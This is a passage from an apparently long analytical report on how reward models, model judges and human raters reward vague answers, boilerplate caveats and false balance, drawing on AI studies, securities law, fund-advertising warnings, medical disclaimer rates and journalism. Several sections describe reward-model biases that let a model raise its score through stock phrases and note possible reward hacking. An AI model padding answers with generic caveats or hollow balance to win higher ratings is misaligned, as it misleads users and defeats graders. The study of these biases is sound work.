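Some of that evidence concerns vagueness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and model judges favour vague answers more than people do. For each of 100 questions about research on language technology, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to cover more aspects of the topic in less detail, then rewrote the result to be specific again. Comparing these two versions is fairer than comparing the vague version with the original, because GPT-4o's editing habits affect both.

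The researchers measure skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the vague version, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice differs from that of most human raters. A skew of 60% would not be a fault if people also chose the vague version 60% of the time, but a model could match that rate and still choose the vague version in different pairs than people do.

Four reward models chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs on average, clearly more often than the human raters did. Their miscalibration, the rate at which they disagreed with the human majority, was above 50%, which is worse than chance. Three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose the vague version more often than people did.

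One question was about how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. The vague answer was a long list of headings, including "Ongoing Challenges", with a few difficulties listed under it but not explained. The reward model scored this answer above the specific one, which people preferred. A judge checking whether an answer "states a limitation" could easily accept that heading.

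The comparison has two weaknesses. The human raters were three of the researchers, because the questions required expertise, so they knew what the study was testing. They agreed with one another fairly well, at 85.7% on the study's measure. The vague version in this example was also a list, and the same reward models preferred more structured answers in 89.5% of pairs in a separate test, so the list format may explain some of the apparent preference for vagueness.

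Vagueness is also different from a caveat. The editing instructions were for breadth without depth and didn't cover warnings or uncertainty. A caveat can be specific, as the ulcer warning is. But a rater can hardly prove either a vague statement or a boilerplate caveat wrong, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may go unpenalized in the training data for this reason.

Reward models can unlearn much of this preference. The researchers took answers that human raters had rejected, made them vaguer, and trained the reward models to rank them below the answers the raters had chosen. Skew towards vagueness fell by about 30 percentage points and miscalibration by about 23. With only 100 test pairs, these estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for miscalibration runs from 9 to 36 points), but both reductions are larger than chance would explain.

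### Adding a caveat and changing little else

A more direct test is to add a caveat to an answer, change nothing else and see whether the score rises. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy ran this kind of test on Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led a public ranking at the time, in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026). A language model first proposed features that might raise scores. Other models then edited answers to add each feature with as few other changes as possible. The researchers counted a feature as a bias if adding it raised the average reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, preferred answers without it.

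The search produced 17 candidates, several of which look like signs of balance or caution. For questions about politics, they included opening with a claim to "provide objective analysis without personal or political bias" and adding a sentence on what would change the model's view. For questions about conspiracy theories, one candidate was suggesting a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. In one example, a user asked whether a shadow government had stolen an election. The original and edited answers both said there was no credible evidence for this, but the edited answer also included the suggestion about a mental health professional.

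All 17 candidate phrases passed a first round of checks, and 10 passed a stricter final test on new questions. Any single phrase therefore needs further testing, and the list as a whole is better evidence that stock phrases can raise a reward. The judge was also a model, so the results do not show that people dislike the additions.

Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may never learn its reward model's bias, because training reinforces only what the language model already writes. In their samples, the line about objective analysis opened 0.4% of answers to political questions, while the suggestion of professional support appeared in 6% of answers about conspiracy theories. Training is therefore more likely to reinforce the suggestion than the opening line.

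He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, found a similar cue in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They added a feature to the lower-scoring of two answers and removed it from the higher-scoring one, then checked whether the scores moved as expected. One of the six suspect features they identified was adding "precise uncertainty ranges or caveats". In their example, the question is about a system whose accuracy should be around 70%, give or take two points. The edited answer repeats the 70% and adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that performance will stay close to it. Nothing in the question supports that confidence figure, so the edit only makes the answer look more careful.

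But the same list includes assertive wording, such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect", so this reward model evidently does not favour caution in general. It may respond to several ways of sounding credible, including both caveats and confidence. The six features came from only 50 pairs of answers, and the researchers call them potential mechanisms of reward hacking.

### What users think of neutral-sounding answers

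None of these experiments asked ordinary users about caveats. The closest large study of users is about politics. Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 contentious topics to 24 language models, and 10,007 Americans compared the anonymised answers in 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

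The researchers also told the models to answer neutrally. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people found these answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them and to consider using the model. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides".

Those words may have helped, but the instruction also changed the content. When asked whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, an Alibaba model argued that it should, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model prompted to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides. An undecided reader would learn more from the Google model's answer, regardless of its wording.

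Hall's essay *AI’s Political Architecture* adds that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. This correlation between two opinions about an answer could arise because slant lowers quality, or because people who like an answer rate it well on everything.

Hall does not treat perceived neutrality as a measure of truth. Hall cites a case from February 2024, in which a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini's reply that each person must decide caused a public row, and Google quickly fixed the problem. The case suggests that a balanced tone is not enough to satisfy people, at least when they already know the answer. Users asking about an unfamiliar medicine may not be able to tell whether "there are considerations on both sides" is a fair summary or an evasion.

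Hall has also suggested that users might see bias in a model that simply adopted a factual tone. If so, a model could lose approval for plainly answering a question that has a clear answer. Hall and co-authors planned to study this with questions on which the facts are clear.

### Approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define neutrality using users' ratings in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval, from 0 to 1, that an answer gets from people on each side of an issue. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer is the one on this frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. The researchers call this the point of maximum equal approval.

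Invented figures show why both steps are necessary.

| Answer | Approval from side 1 | Approval from side 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for side 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Presents both cases | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Refuses to discuss the issue | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Argues for side 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but it is not on the frontier, because both sides prefer the answer that presents both cases. The definition therefore picks that answer.

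To test the idea, the researchers took 200 questions on 20 divisive issues in US politics from Reddit posts. They collected ordinary answers from five models and had GPT-5.4 write three more, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced version contained a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Each of 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each.

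The balanced version reached maximum equal approval more often than any other kind of answer. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of it was also less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer arguing their own side. Giving both sides equal space did not guarantee equal approval, because one side could have found its paragraph weak or distrusted AI more.

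These results cover questions about values, such as whether people favour carbon taxes. The researchers deliberately left out purely factual disputes, such as whether the climate is changing. When both sides of a value question accept an answer, that is a good sign that it describes them fairly. Agreement is much weaker evidence on whether a medicine is safe for someone who has had an ulcer. Supporters and critics of the medicine could all approve of an answer that leaves out the ulcer if neither group knows that it matters.

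Asking raters about fairness instead of approval would probably not solve this. Participants also rated whether the answer was biased, fair and a good summary, whether it included their own view, and whether they trusted the model and would use it. All these ratings correlated strongly. Stray and colleagues note the same pattern in studies of news, where judgements of accuracy, completeness and honesty behave like a single attitude. A fairness question in a user survey may therefore measure little more than whether people liked the answer.

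### Separating balance from its signs

Raters may favour balanced answers because those answers are better. Both political studies partly support this explanation. Most models' ordinary answers leaned to one side, so the neutral and balanced versions corrected a real fault and included arguments that a one-sided answer would have left out. If that explains the whole preference, raters are judging correctly and developers can learn from their ratings.

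Neither study shows how much of the preference came from the signs. The neutrality instruction changed both the arguments and the wording. Stray and colleagues' balanced answer always combined two sets of arguments with a sentence about reasonable disagreement. Wang and colleagues held most of the answer constant, but they measured the responses of a reward model and a model judge. Hall warns that models' ratings of political bias often differ from people's, so human raters might react differently.

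The research lacks an experiment in which people rate the same facts with and without the signs of balance. Such an experiment would need four answers to the ulcer question.

| | Plain | With signs of balance |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | The medicine helps prevent heart attacks and can cause bleeding. | The same, plus "This is a complex decision that calls for careful consideration." |
| Specific facts | Per 1,000 people like this user, it prevents about 10 heart attacks and causes about 16 serious bleeds. | The same, plus the same sentence. |

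Each participant would rate one answer. With F = 1 for specific facts, B = 1 for signs of balance, and 0 otherwise, the average ratings would follow

rating = a + fF + bB + iFB.

Here f is the credit for specific facts in a plain answer, b is the credit for adding the signs to general facts, and i is any change in the credit for the signs when the facts are specific. If raters respond only to information, b and i should both be zero. If b is positive, raters credit the signs alone. If b is larger than f, they would rate the general answer with a stock sentence above the plain answer that mentions the bleeds, and training on their ratings would push the model towards the less informative answer.

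The experiment works only if the added sentence conveys no information. "Experts disagree about this medicine" would be a factual claim, and raters would be right to respond to it. The answers without the added sentence should contain an equally long one unrelated to balance, so that the experiment does not measure raters' preference for longer text.

A further version could replace the bleeding risk with mild nausea and keep everything else, including length, as similar as possible. Raters who know about the bleeding risk should mark this version down. If raters who don't know about it score the two versions equally, they trust an answer that mentions a trivial drawback as much as one that mentions the drawback that should decide the matter.

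## Boilerplate caveats

An answer can earn credit on a rubric, and perhaps a rater's trust, by including a caveat that would fit almost any question. To judge how much harm this does, we need a way to tell such caveats from useful warnings, and evidence of how readers respond to each.

### The substitution test

A simple test for boilerplate is to move the caveat to an answer about a case where the danger in question is absent. If the caveat still fits, it gives the reader no information about that danger. Any names in the caveat should be changed to match the new case, because "aspirin can have side effects" is no more specific than "this medicine can have side effects".

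Suppose the second case is a user with no history of ulcers who asks about a hay fever tablet.

| Sentence in the ulcer answer | Kind of sentence | Does it fit the hay fever answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to your doctor before starting any medicine. | Boilerplate caveat | Yes |
| This answer is not medical advice. | Legal disclaimer | Yes |
| Your past ulcer roughly doubles your risk of a serious bleed. | Specific warning | No |
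| The trials lasted five years, so the risk after that is uncertain. | Calibrated statement of uncertainty | Only if trials of the tablet were equally long |

A legal disclaimer can be added to any response because its purpose is to limit the developer's responsibility, which it might do even if no user learned anything from it.

A statement of uncertainty is calibrated when the doubt it expresses matches the evidence. For example, about 70% of the claims a model calls 70% likely should turn out to be true. Calibrated statements therefore have to change from question to question as the evidence does, but a boilerplate caveat such as "Results vary from person to person" stays the same whether the evidence is strong or weak.

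The test's result is a matter of degree. A warning about bleeding applies to every medicine that thins the blood but not to hay fever tablets, so it is informative to some readers. A warning about bleeding after an ulcer applies to far fewer cases and is more informative to this user.

A sentence can also be specific but worthless. The "80–90% confidence" in He and colleagues' reward-model example applied to only one question, but nothing in that question supported it. A judge still has to check whether specific wording is true, because the substitution test only detects generic wording.

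### Why a constant caveat carries no information

The Bayes' rule calculation for admissions of fault also applies to cautions. How much a reader can learn from a caution depends on how often it appears in dangerous cases compared with safe ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 questions involve a danger. A generic caveat appears in 95% of answers whether or not there is a danger. A specific warning appears in 80% of answers when there is a danger and 5% when there isn't.

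| | Dangerous cases with it (of 100) | Safe cases with it (of 900) | Chance of danger if present | Chance of danger if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic caveat | 95 | 855 | 95/950 = 10% | 5/50 = 10% |
| Specific warning | 80 | 45 | 80/125 = 64% | 20/875 = 2% |

The generic caveat leaves the reader's estimate of the chance of danger at 10%. The specific warning raises it to 64%, and its absence lowers it. Seeing a caution multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of the caution's rate in dangerous cases to its rate in safe ones. That ratio is 1 for the generic caveat and 16 for the specific warning, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9.

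But the generic caveat covers more of the dangerous cases, 95 compared with 80. A judge who checks only whether answers to dangerous questions contain a caution would prefer it. The judge would notice its fault only by also checking the safe cases.

The calculation assumes the reader already knows that 10% of cases are dangerous. Someone who thinks AI answers are always reliable could learn from "AI can make mistakes" that some are not. But a reader needs this information about the general rate of danger only once, and it doesn't help them pick out the dangerous answers.

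### Meaningful and boilerplate warnings in US law

American courts have had to make a similar distinction, because a caveat can give a company legal protection. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 limits investors' lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. Under the text in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), a company is not liable for a forecast if it identifies the statement as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the actual results materially different.

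A federal appeals court applied this provision in *Slayton v. American Express* in 2010. Investors who bought American Express stock between July 1999 and July 2001 argued that the company had misled them. According to Latham & Watkins' *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA*, the company had warned in its quarterly report that "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" (the market for riskier bonds) could cause further losses on its investments and make results differ from its predictions.

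The court found this warning too vague to protect the company. Under the standard it adopted, quoted in the National Law Review, warnings must be "extensive and specific" and relate to the particular company. A "vague or blanket (boilerplate) disclaimer" that merely warns of risk does not qualify.

The American Express warning had some content, since it would fit only companies that held high-yield bonds. But it would fit any of them, and investors could learn little from it except that losses could grow if the market for those bonds got worse. The court's standard is therefore stricter than a rubric criterion such as "names a risk", which this warning would meet.

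American Express lost one defence because its caveat was vague, but it still won the case. The law also protects a forecast if the plaintiffs cannot show that the company knew it was false, and the judges held in the opinion on FindLaw that these plaintiffs had not set out facts to show this.

Under the legal test, a company also cannot rely on a warning about a possible risk when it knows that the risk is already occurring, as Pillsbury's *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful* explains. A model does something similar if it tells a user who has just mentioned an ulcer that "some people may have a higher risk of bleeding." The sentence is true, but it describes a general possibility when the model could have told the user that the risk applies to them.

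FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* describes an earlier case, *Harris*, in which the court held that a caution can be meaningful even if it omits the risk that eventually causes the harm, as long as it identifies important factors. According to the article, courts may be less forgiving when a company knowingly leaves out a risk. A rubric built on this principle would require the important risks the model could know about, without rewarding an exhaustive list.

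A court's assessment of a warning's text doesn't establish how investors respond to it. CFO reports an experiment in which people read a beverage company's press release with or without cautionary disclaimers. Those who saw the disclaimers rated the information less reliable (4.86 versus 5.36 on a seven-point scale), but both groups lowered their estimates of the company's value by about the same amount.

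### Readers who notice a warning and misapply it

The most direct evidence on standard warnings comes from mutual fund advertisements. In the US, those that quote a fund's past returns must warn that past returns do not guarantee future returns and that investors could lose money. Funds with high past returns generally do not go on to do better than others. *Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010) tested this disclaimer and found it "completely ineffective". The warning did not make people less willing to invest in the advertised funds or lower the returns they expected.

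In *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) found an explanation other than people not reading such warnings. They showed 167 people advertisements for two invented funds with equal average returns, one of which had risen steadily while the other had no pattern. The advertisements covered 4 to 11 quarters, and some included the sentence "past performance does not guarantee future results".

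People preferred the rising fund, especially when the advertisement showed a longer record. The warning did not change this. Yet 81% of those shown the warning later recognised it, compared with 7% of those not shown it, so most readers had noticed it.

The researchers then asked what the sentence meant. On a nine-point scale, people agreed most (7.02) that past performance is "a helpful but uncertain indicator" of future performance. They tended to disagree (4.29) that past performance is completely irrelevant. They took the warning as a reminder that nothing is certain, which they already believed, and kept using past returns to choose a fund.

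A boilerplate caveat in an AI answer could fail in the same way. A user who reads that "results vary from person to person" may conclude that the medicine is a good choice with the usual uncertainty. That conclusion may be wrong for someone with a past ulcer, even though they read and understood the caveat.

Inattention could still add to the problem outside the laboratory. Through habituation, people respond less to a warning the more often they have seen it. A reader who skims many AI answers may register only that each contains some caution. If nearly all of them do, a specific warning that looks like the generic ones leaves that reader's estimate of danger near 10%, while a careful reader's would reach 64%. Johnson and colleagues' participants saw the warning in a single session with little else to read, so their high recognition rate is weak evidence about habituation. Financial Advisor's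 *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* reports that Mercer and colleagues said their own study probably overstated the effect of warnings, because participants read the advertisements more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine would.

### What marks the warnings that work

Different wording can change what people choose. Mercer and colleagues also tried a stronger disclaimer, in which they told readers not to expect the fund's past performance to continue and warned that strong performance "is often a matter of chance". It appeared to be much more effective than the required one, but it did not completely dissuade the student participants.

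Johnson and colleagues tested a blunter warning, which cited scientific research finding that funds do no better than luck and concluded that "their past performance is irrelevant". Among 120 people who each saw one advertisement, willingness to buy the fund averaged 5.68 on a nine-point scale with this warning and 6.59 with the standard one. Moving the warnings from the bottom of the advertisement to the top had no detectable effect on willingness to buy.

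In a further experiment, 70 people chose between a fund with a long record of gains and one with a short record. Those who saw the standard warning preferred the long record, while those who saw the blunt one had no clear preference. But when the researchers asked both groups to divide $1,000 between the funds, the difference in how much they put in the fund with the long record ($604 and $541) was small enough to be due to chance.

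In *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, Newall and Parker used short warnings. They asked 1,003 people to choose one of four funds with similar strategies. Past returns ranged from 2% to 8% a year, and the funds with the highest returns also charged the highest fees. The best choice was the fund with the lowest fees, because fees reduce future returns and past returns do not predict them. Participants earned a larger bonus for choosing that fund.

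| Point of the warning | Chose the highest past returns | Chose the lowest fees |
|---|---|---|
| Past performance does not guarantee future results (standard) | 43.1% | 12.3% |
| Fees are a permanent loss of wealth | 38.0% | 14.7% |
| Fees are the most important single factor | 32.7% | 17.9% |
| Some people go by past performance, but low-fee funds do best | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The last two warnings improved choices by more than chance would explain, but even with the most effective wording, nearly four in five people failed to choose the best fund.

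Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton included a group that saw no warning, which Newall and Parker had not done. Among 400 experienced investors, those who saw the standard warning were no more likely to choose the low-fee fund than those who saw none. The standard warning also failed to help 596 people who had never invested, but a warning about the benefits of low-fee funds did help them. For people with low financial literacy, the standard warning shifted choices towards the high-fee fund.

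None of the successful warnings would pass the substitution test for specificity, because each would fit an advertisement for any mutual fund. The advertisement encouraged readers to believe that a fund's past returns predict its future ones. The effective warnings contradicted this general belief directly or pointed to a better basis for choosing a fund, while the standard warning did neither. A generic sentence can therefore be useful when readers are wrong about the general rule, but they still need another source for the facts of the particular case.

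An effective warning can also be inaccurate. In their blunt warning, Johnson and colleagues state that funds cannot beat luck, but their own literature review mentions research that found lasting differences between funds, for example because of costs. A developer who judged warnings only by how much they influenced readers would reward exaggeration.

Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the effects of mandatory disclaimers in advertising*, are more pessimistic about warnings. They report that mandated messages increased confusion in all 18 relevant experiments they found. In the 15 that examined perceptions, attitudes or decisions, the messages were ineffective or harmful. But the wording that helped in the fund experiments was the researchers' own, not what regulators required. The failures Green and Armstrong collected may therefore reflect the messages governments chose more than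 a general inability of warnings to inform.

### When disclosure makes the advice worse

A caveat can also affect the person who gives the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) examines advisers who disclose a conflict of interest, such as a payment that depends on what the client decides. Disclosure should help clients discount the advice, but the paper found that people generally don't discount it enough, and that advisers who disclose may exaggerate more. An adviser who has warned the client can feel morally entitled to give biased advice, and has a reason to overstate it to make up for the expected discount.

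If disclosure leads the adviser to add more exaggeration than the client discounts, the client ends up worse off than with no disclosure. Suppose an honest estimate of a house's value is $300,000 and an adviser with a hidden interest gives $330,000. After disclosing the interest, the adviser gives $350,000 and the client takes off $10,000. The client now believes the house is worth $340,000, which is further from the honest estimate than the original $330,000. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both of the adviser's motives in later experiments and again describes disclosure as something that can backfire.

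Other laboratory studies found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker review the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). Some researchers argue that feedback, penalties and social norms limit the harm in real life. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying, which is rarely how bias appears in medicine.

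A similar pattern could arise in a language model without any feeling of entitlement. If a rubric adds up points across criteria and gives credit for a caveat, that credit can offset the points lost for an overconfident claim elsewhere in the answer. Training could then make both caveats and overconfident claims more common. This is an inference from how additive scoring works, and the experiments on human advisers do not test it.

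### AI warnings and the decision to rely on a model

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic AI disclaimer with more detailed information in an experiment with 500 American adults. A baseline group of 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each card named and explained a risk, gave an example of it in a health conversation, and explained what was wrong with the model's reply.

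In the second group, some people read about risks in general and others about risks specific to health. Half of each subgroup also read how language models work and why the risks arise. Everyone then saw the same five scripted health conversations, on topics from diabetes to loneliness, before answering questions about trust.

| Average on a five-point scale | Generic disclaimer only | Risk cards |
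|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The fall in trust had an effect size of d = −0.45, meaning the averages differ by a little under half of the typical spread between individuals. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect. The small difference in confidence was the opposite of what the researchers predicted and could easily be due to chance.

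This is what one would expect if people learned from the cards how often answers were wrong, but not which ones. Participants' comments fit this reading. Many resolved to be careful and check important information, but few explained what they would check or how. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with a warning about smoking, where the right response is obvious once someone accepts the risk.

The effect depended on prior knowledge. In the baseline group, people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The risk cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. Confidence rose only among participants who already knew more, and it fell among those who least enjoy thinking through complex information. These comparisons were exploratory, and the knowledge test had only two questions.

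Every group saw a disclaimer or warning, so the experiment cannot show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect by itself. The −0.45 measures only how much further the detailed cards lowered trust. The baseline group also did not do the card exercise, so some of the difference may come from spending several minutes thinking about what AI gets wrong. Lower trust is an improvement only for people who trusted the model too much, and the researchers did not test whether anyone became better at telling good answers from bad ones.

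Each participant saw the cards once, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the effect would persist with repeated use. This matters because a warning might appear under every answer a person reads for years.

### How often models add disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* that models' use of medical caveats fell over time, whereas we might expect it to rise if training rewards boilerplate caveats. They put 500 medical questions, based on common internet searches, to models released from 2022 to 2025, asking each question three times.

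| Year of the models | Average share of answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the later figures are averages across models with very different rates. Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers in 2024, while most of the others had few or none. However, the rate also fell within companies, with OpenAI's models going from 26.3% to zero.

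Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, and deliberately excluded recommendations to see a doctor. Their result therefore shows that one kind of boilerplate nearly disappeared, but not what happened to other kinds. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the criteria that improved most under rubric training included advising the user to consult a healthcare provider, which Sharma and colleagues would not have counted.

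The old disclaimers were also poorly matched to the danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions, the category that covers the ulcer question.

Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers in answers about medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and to more than a quarter of those about mammograms and skin images. A simple average over the four models from 2025 would be about 10%, which is a much smaller decline.

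Disclaimers were somewhat more common in answers about higher-risk images. In 2023, GPT-4 Turbo attached one to 52% of its answers about the most suspicious mammograms and to about 30% of its answers about the other categories. The first rate is less than twice the second, compared with 16 times for the specific warning in the invented example, so a patient could learn very little from seeing the disclaimer.

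Reis and colleagues (2026) used a broader measure in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. A doctor and a psychologist rated the urgency of 227 real questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms as low, intermediate or high. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3) answered all the questions in July 2025. GPT-4o then rated each answer on a scale from no disclaimer, through a general disclaimer, advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist and a plain referral, to an urgent referral.

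Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional in some form. This is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' figure of under 1%, because they counted disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor", which models had largely stopped writing, and not advice to see a doctor.

All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent questions, but how informative a referral is depends on its wording. In Reis and colleagues' counts, a plain or urgent referral appeared in 156 of 160 answers to high-urgency questions and in 617 of the 748 other answers. By Bayes' rule, seeing one raises the chance that the case is highly urgent only from 18% to 20%. An urgent referral is more informative because it appeared in 15 of 308 answers to low-urgency questions (about 5%) but was the most common type of advice from Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 in high-urgency cases.

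These models could evidently adapt their advice to the case, which suggests that not all their caution was boilerplate. Much of the routine advice was also correct, since human raters judged two-thirds of the questions urgent enough to recommend seeing a professional. But GPT-4o's ratings of the answers agreed only moderately well with doctors' ratings, and nobody checked whether the medical advice itself was right. Neither study identifies how the companies trained their models, so neither can show whether rubrics caused the patterns. Both cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

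### The case for keeping disclaimers

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous because users may mistake a fluent answer for one that a clinician has approved, and even an accurate model does not replace an examination. They want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer suited to the seriousness of the question and the risk of misunderstanding. Reis and colleagues likewise consider a generic disclaimer or referral the minimum standard for such answers.

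The direct evidence on whether AI disclaimers help is mixed. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers alone did little to change how people perceived AI-generated content, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. The second result suggests that a caveat can work as a reminder even when it contains nothing new.

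Advice can also be right for everyone while containing no information specific to anyone's case. Suppose again that 10% of questions involve a danger and that neither the model nor the user can tell which. If missing a danger does more than ten times as much harm as a needless visit to the doctor, everyone should go, and a model that recommends a visit in every answer is giving good advice. This argument is weaker when the model has information that separates the cases, or when needless visits are costly. Reis and colleagues warn that routine referrals could lead to overuse of health services.

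A rubric can therefore reasonably include a criterion for a standard disclaimer, as long as meeting it does not excuse leaving out a specific warning. For the user with the past ulcer, "talk to your doctor first, because your ulcer makes a serious bleed more likely" gives the usual advice and the reason for it, so the user also knows what to raise at the appointment.

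## False balance

An answer creates false balance when it presents positions or considerations as more equal than the evidence supports, and it can do this without using boilerplate. Research on journalism often uses a narrower definition. *Effect of falsely balanced media coverage of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2012), a conference abstract, applies the term to reports that give equal treatment to a view with overwhelming evidence and a view with little or none, without mentioning which has the stronger evidence.

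The narrow definition works for disputes about facts, but users also ask AI models to help with decisions and to discuss values. Three different things can be unequal:

- the evidence for two claims, when studies strongly support one and hardly support the other;
- the size of a benefit and a harm, when good trials have established both but one is much larger;
- the support for two value judgements, when many more people hold one than the other.

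### Four test cases

| Question | What is unequal | What a proportionate answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | The evidence | A plain no, with the reasons |
| Should a user with a past ulcer take the medicine? | The size of the benefit and the harm | Both numbers for this user |
| Should a country abolish the death penalty? | Perhaps the number of supporters | The best case for each side, and the evidence on any factual claims |
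| Do bacteria cause stomach ulcers? (asked in the early 1980s) | The evidence at the time | The usual explanation, the new one, and how little anyone had tested it |

The claim that vaccines cause autism is a clear example. In 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study whose lead author, Andrew Wakefield, claimed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Columbia Journalism Review's *Sticking with the truth* (2013) recounts how the journalist Brian Deer later exposed the work as deeply flawed. An answer with one paragraph for the link and one against it would be falsely balanced even if every sentence were accurate.

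In the medicine example, the evidence for the benefit and the harm is equally good, because both come from the same trials. What matters is their size and how bad each outcome is. If the medicine prevents B heart attacks and causes H bleeds, and a heart attack is v times as bad as a bleed, the benefit outweighs the harm when

vB > H, or v > H/B.

H/B is 8/10 = 0.8 for the average patient in the example and 16/10 = 1.6 for someone with a past ulcer. A person who considers the two outcomes equally bad (v = 1) should therefore take the medicine in the average case but refuse it after an ulcer, while a person who considers a heart attack twice as bad should take it in both. The right choice depends on people's preferences, but they need the numbers to apply them.

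An answer about the death penalty can reasonably give each side's moral arguments equal space, because no study can establish how much retribution matters compared with mercy. But the dispute also involves factual questions, such as whether executions deter murder and how often courts convict innocent people, and the answer should follow the evidence on those. If 70% of a country favours executions, the answer can report that figure, but it has no reason to give that side 70% of the words on either the moral or the factual questions.

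Whether an answer shows false balance has to depend on the evidence available when it was written, even if a minority view later proves correct. In the early 1980s the Australian physicians Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, while most specialists blamed acid and stress. Marshall and Warren were right, and they won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005. An answer written in 1983 that called the question evenly balanced would still have overstated the evidence then available for their view.

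In 1983, it would have been a mistake to omit the bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers or to call it refuted. Hardly anyone had tested it, whereas researchers have looked for a link between vaccines and autism many times and not found one. A count of experts could look much the same in both cases, so a good answer states whether a minority view has failed its tests or has not yet been tested.

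### Why reporters adopted balance

The idea that news should be impartial is fairly recent. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) traces it to news agencies of the mid-to-late 19th century, which sold bare facts to newspapers and left the commentary to them. In *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (2025), the philosopher Terzian writes that balance became routine in British and American journalism in the first half of the 20th century. Terzian attributes this to admiration for scientific objectivity, pressure on journalists to act as neutral professionals, and concern that citizens should be free to make up their own minds.

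Those are good reasons, but balance also spread because it is easy. A reporter on a deadline often lacks the time or training to check a scientific claim, but can quote someone who disagrees after one phone call. Dunwoody and Peters, two communication researchers whom Terzian quotes, called balance a "surrogate for validity checks". A rubric criterion such as "presents both sides" has the same appeal, because a judge can confirm that two sides are present without knowing which is right.

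Balance also protects the reporter from complaints. Menzner and Leidner cite a 2018 survey in which about 40% of respondents considered the BBC biased, with 22% saying it leaned left and 18% saying it leaned right. Of those who called themselves right-wing, 50% saw a left-wing bias, while 41% of those who called themselves left-wing saw a right-wing one. An editor who expects complaints from both sides can defend equal time more easily than a judgement about the evidence.

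The BBC's editorial guidelines call for "due weight", not equal weight, but its coverage can fall short of that standard. Terzian describes research by Hughes and colleagues on the 2019 British election, when the governing Conservative Party claimed to be building 40 new hospitals. Public documents showed that it was not. The BBC's fact-checking page reported this, but its main television bulletin set the prime minister's claim against a rebuttal from the opposition leader and left viewers to choose between them. Lack of time cannot explain the bulletin, because the BBC had already checked the claim. Hughes and colleagues suggest that editors feared appearing biased.

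### How newspapers covered climate change

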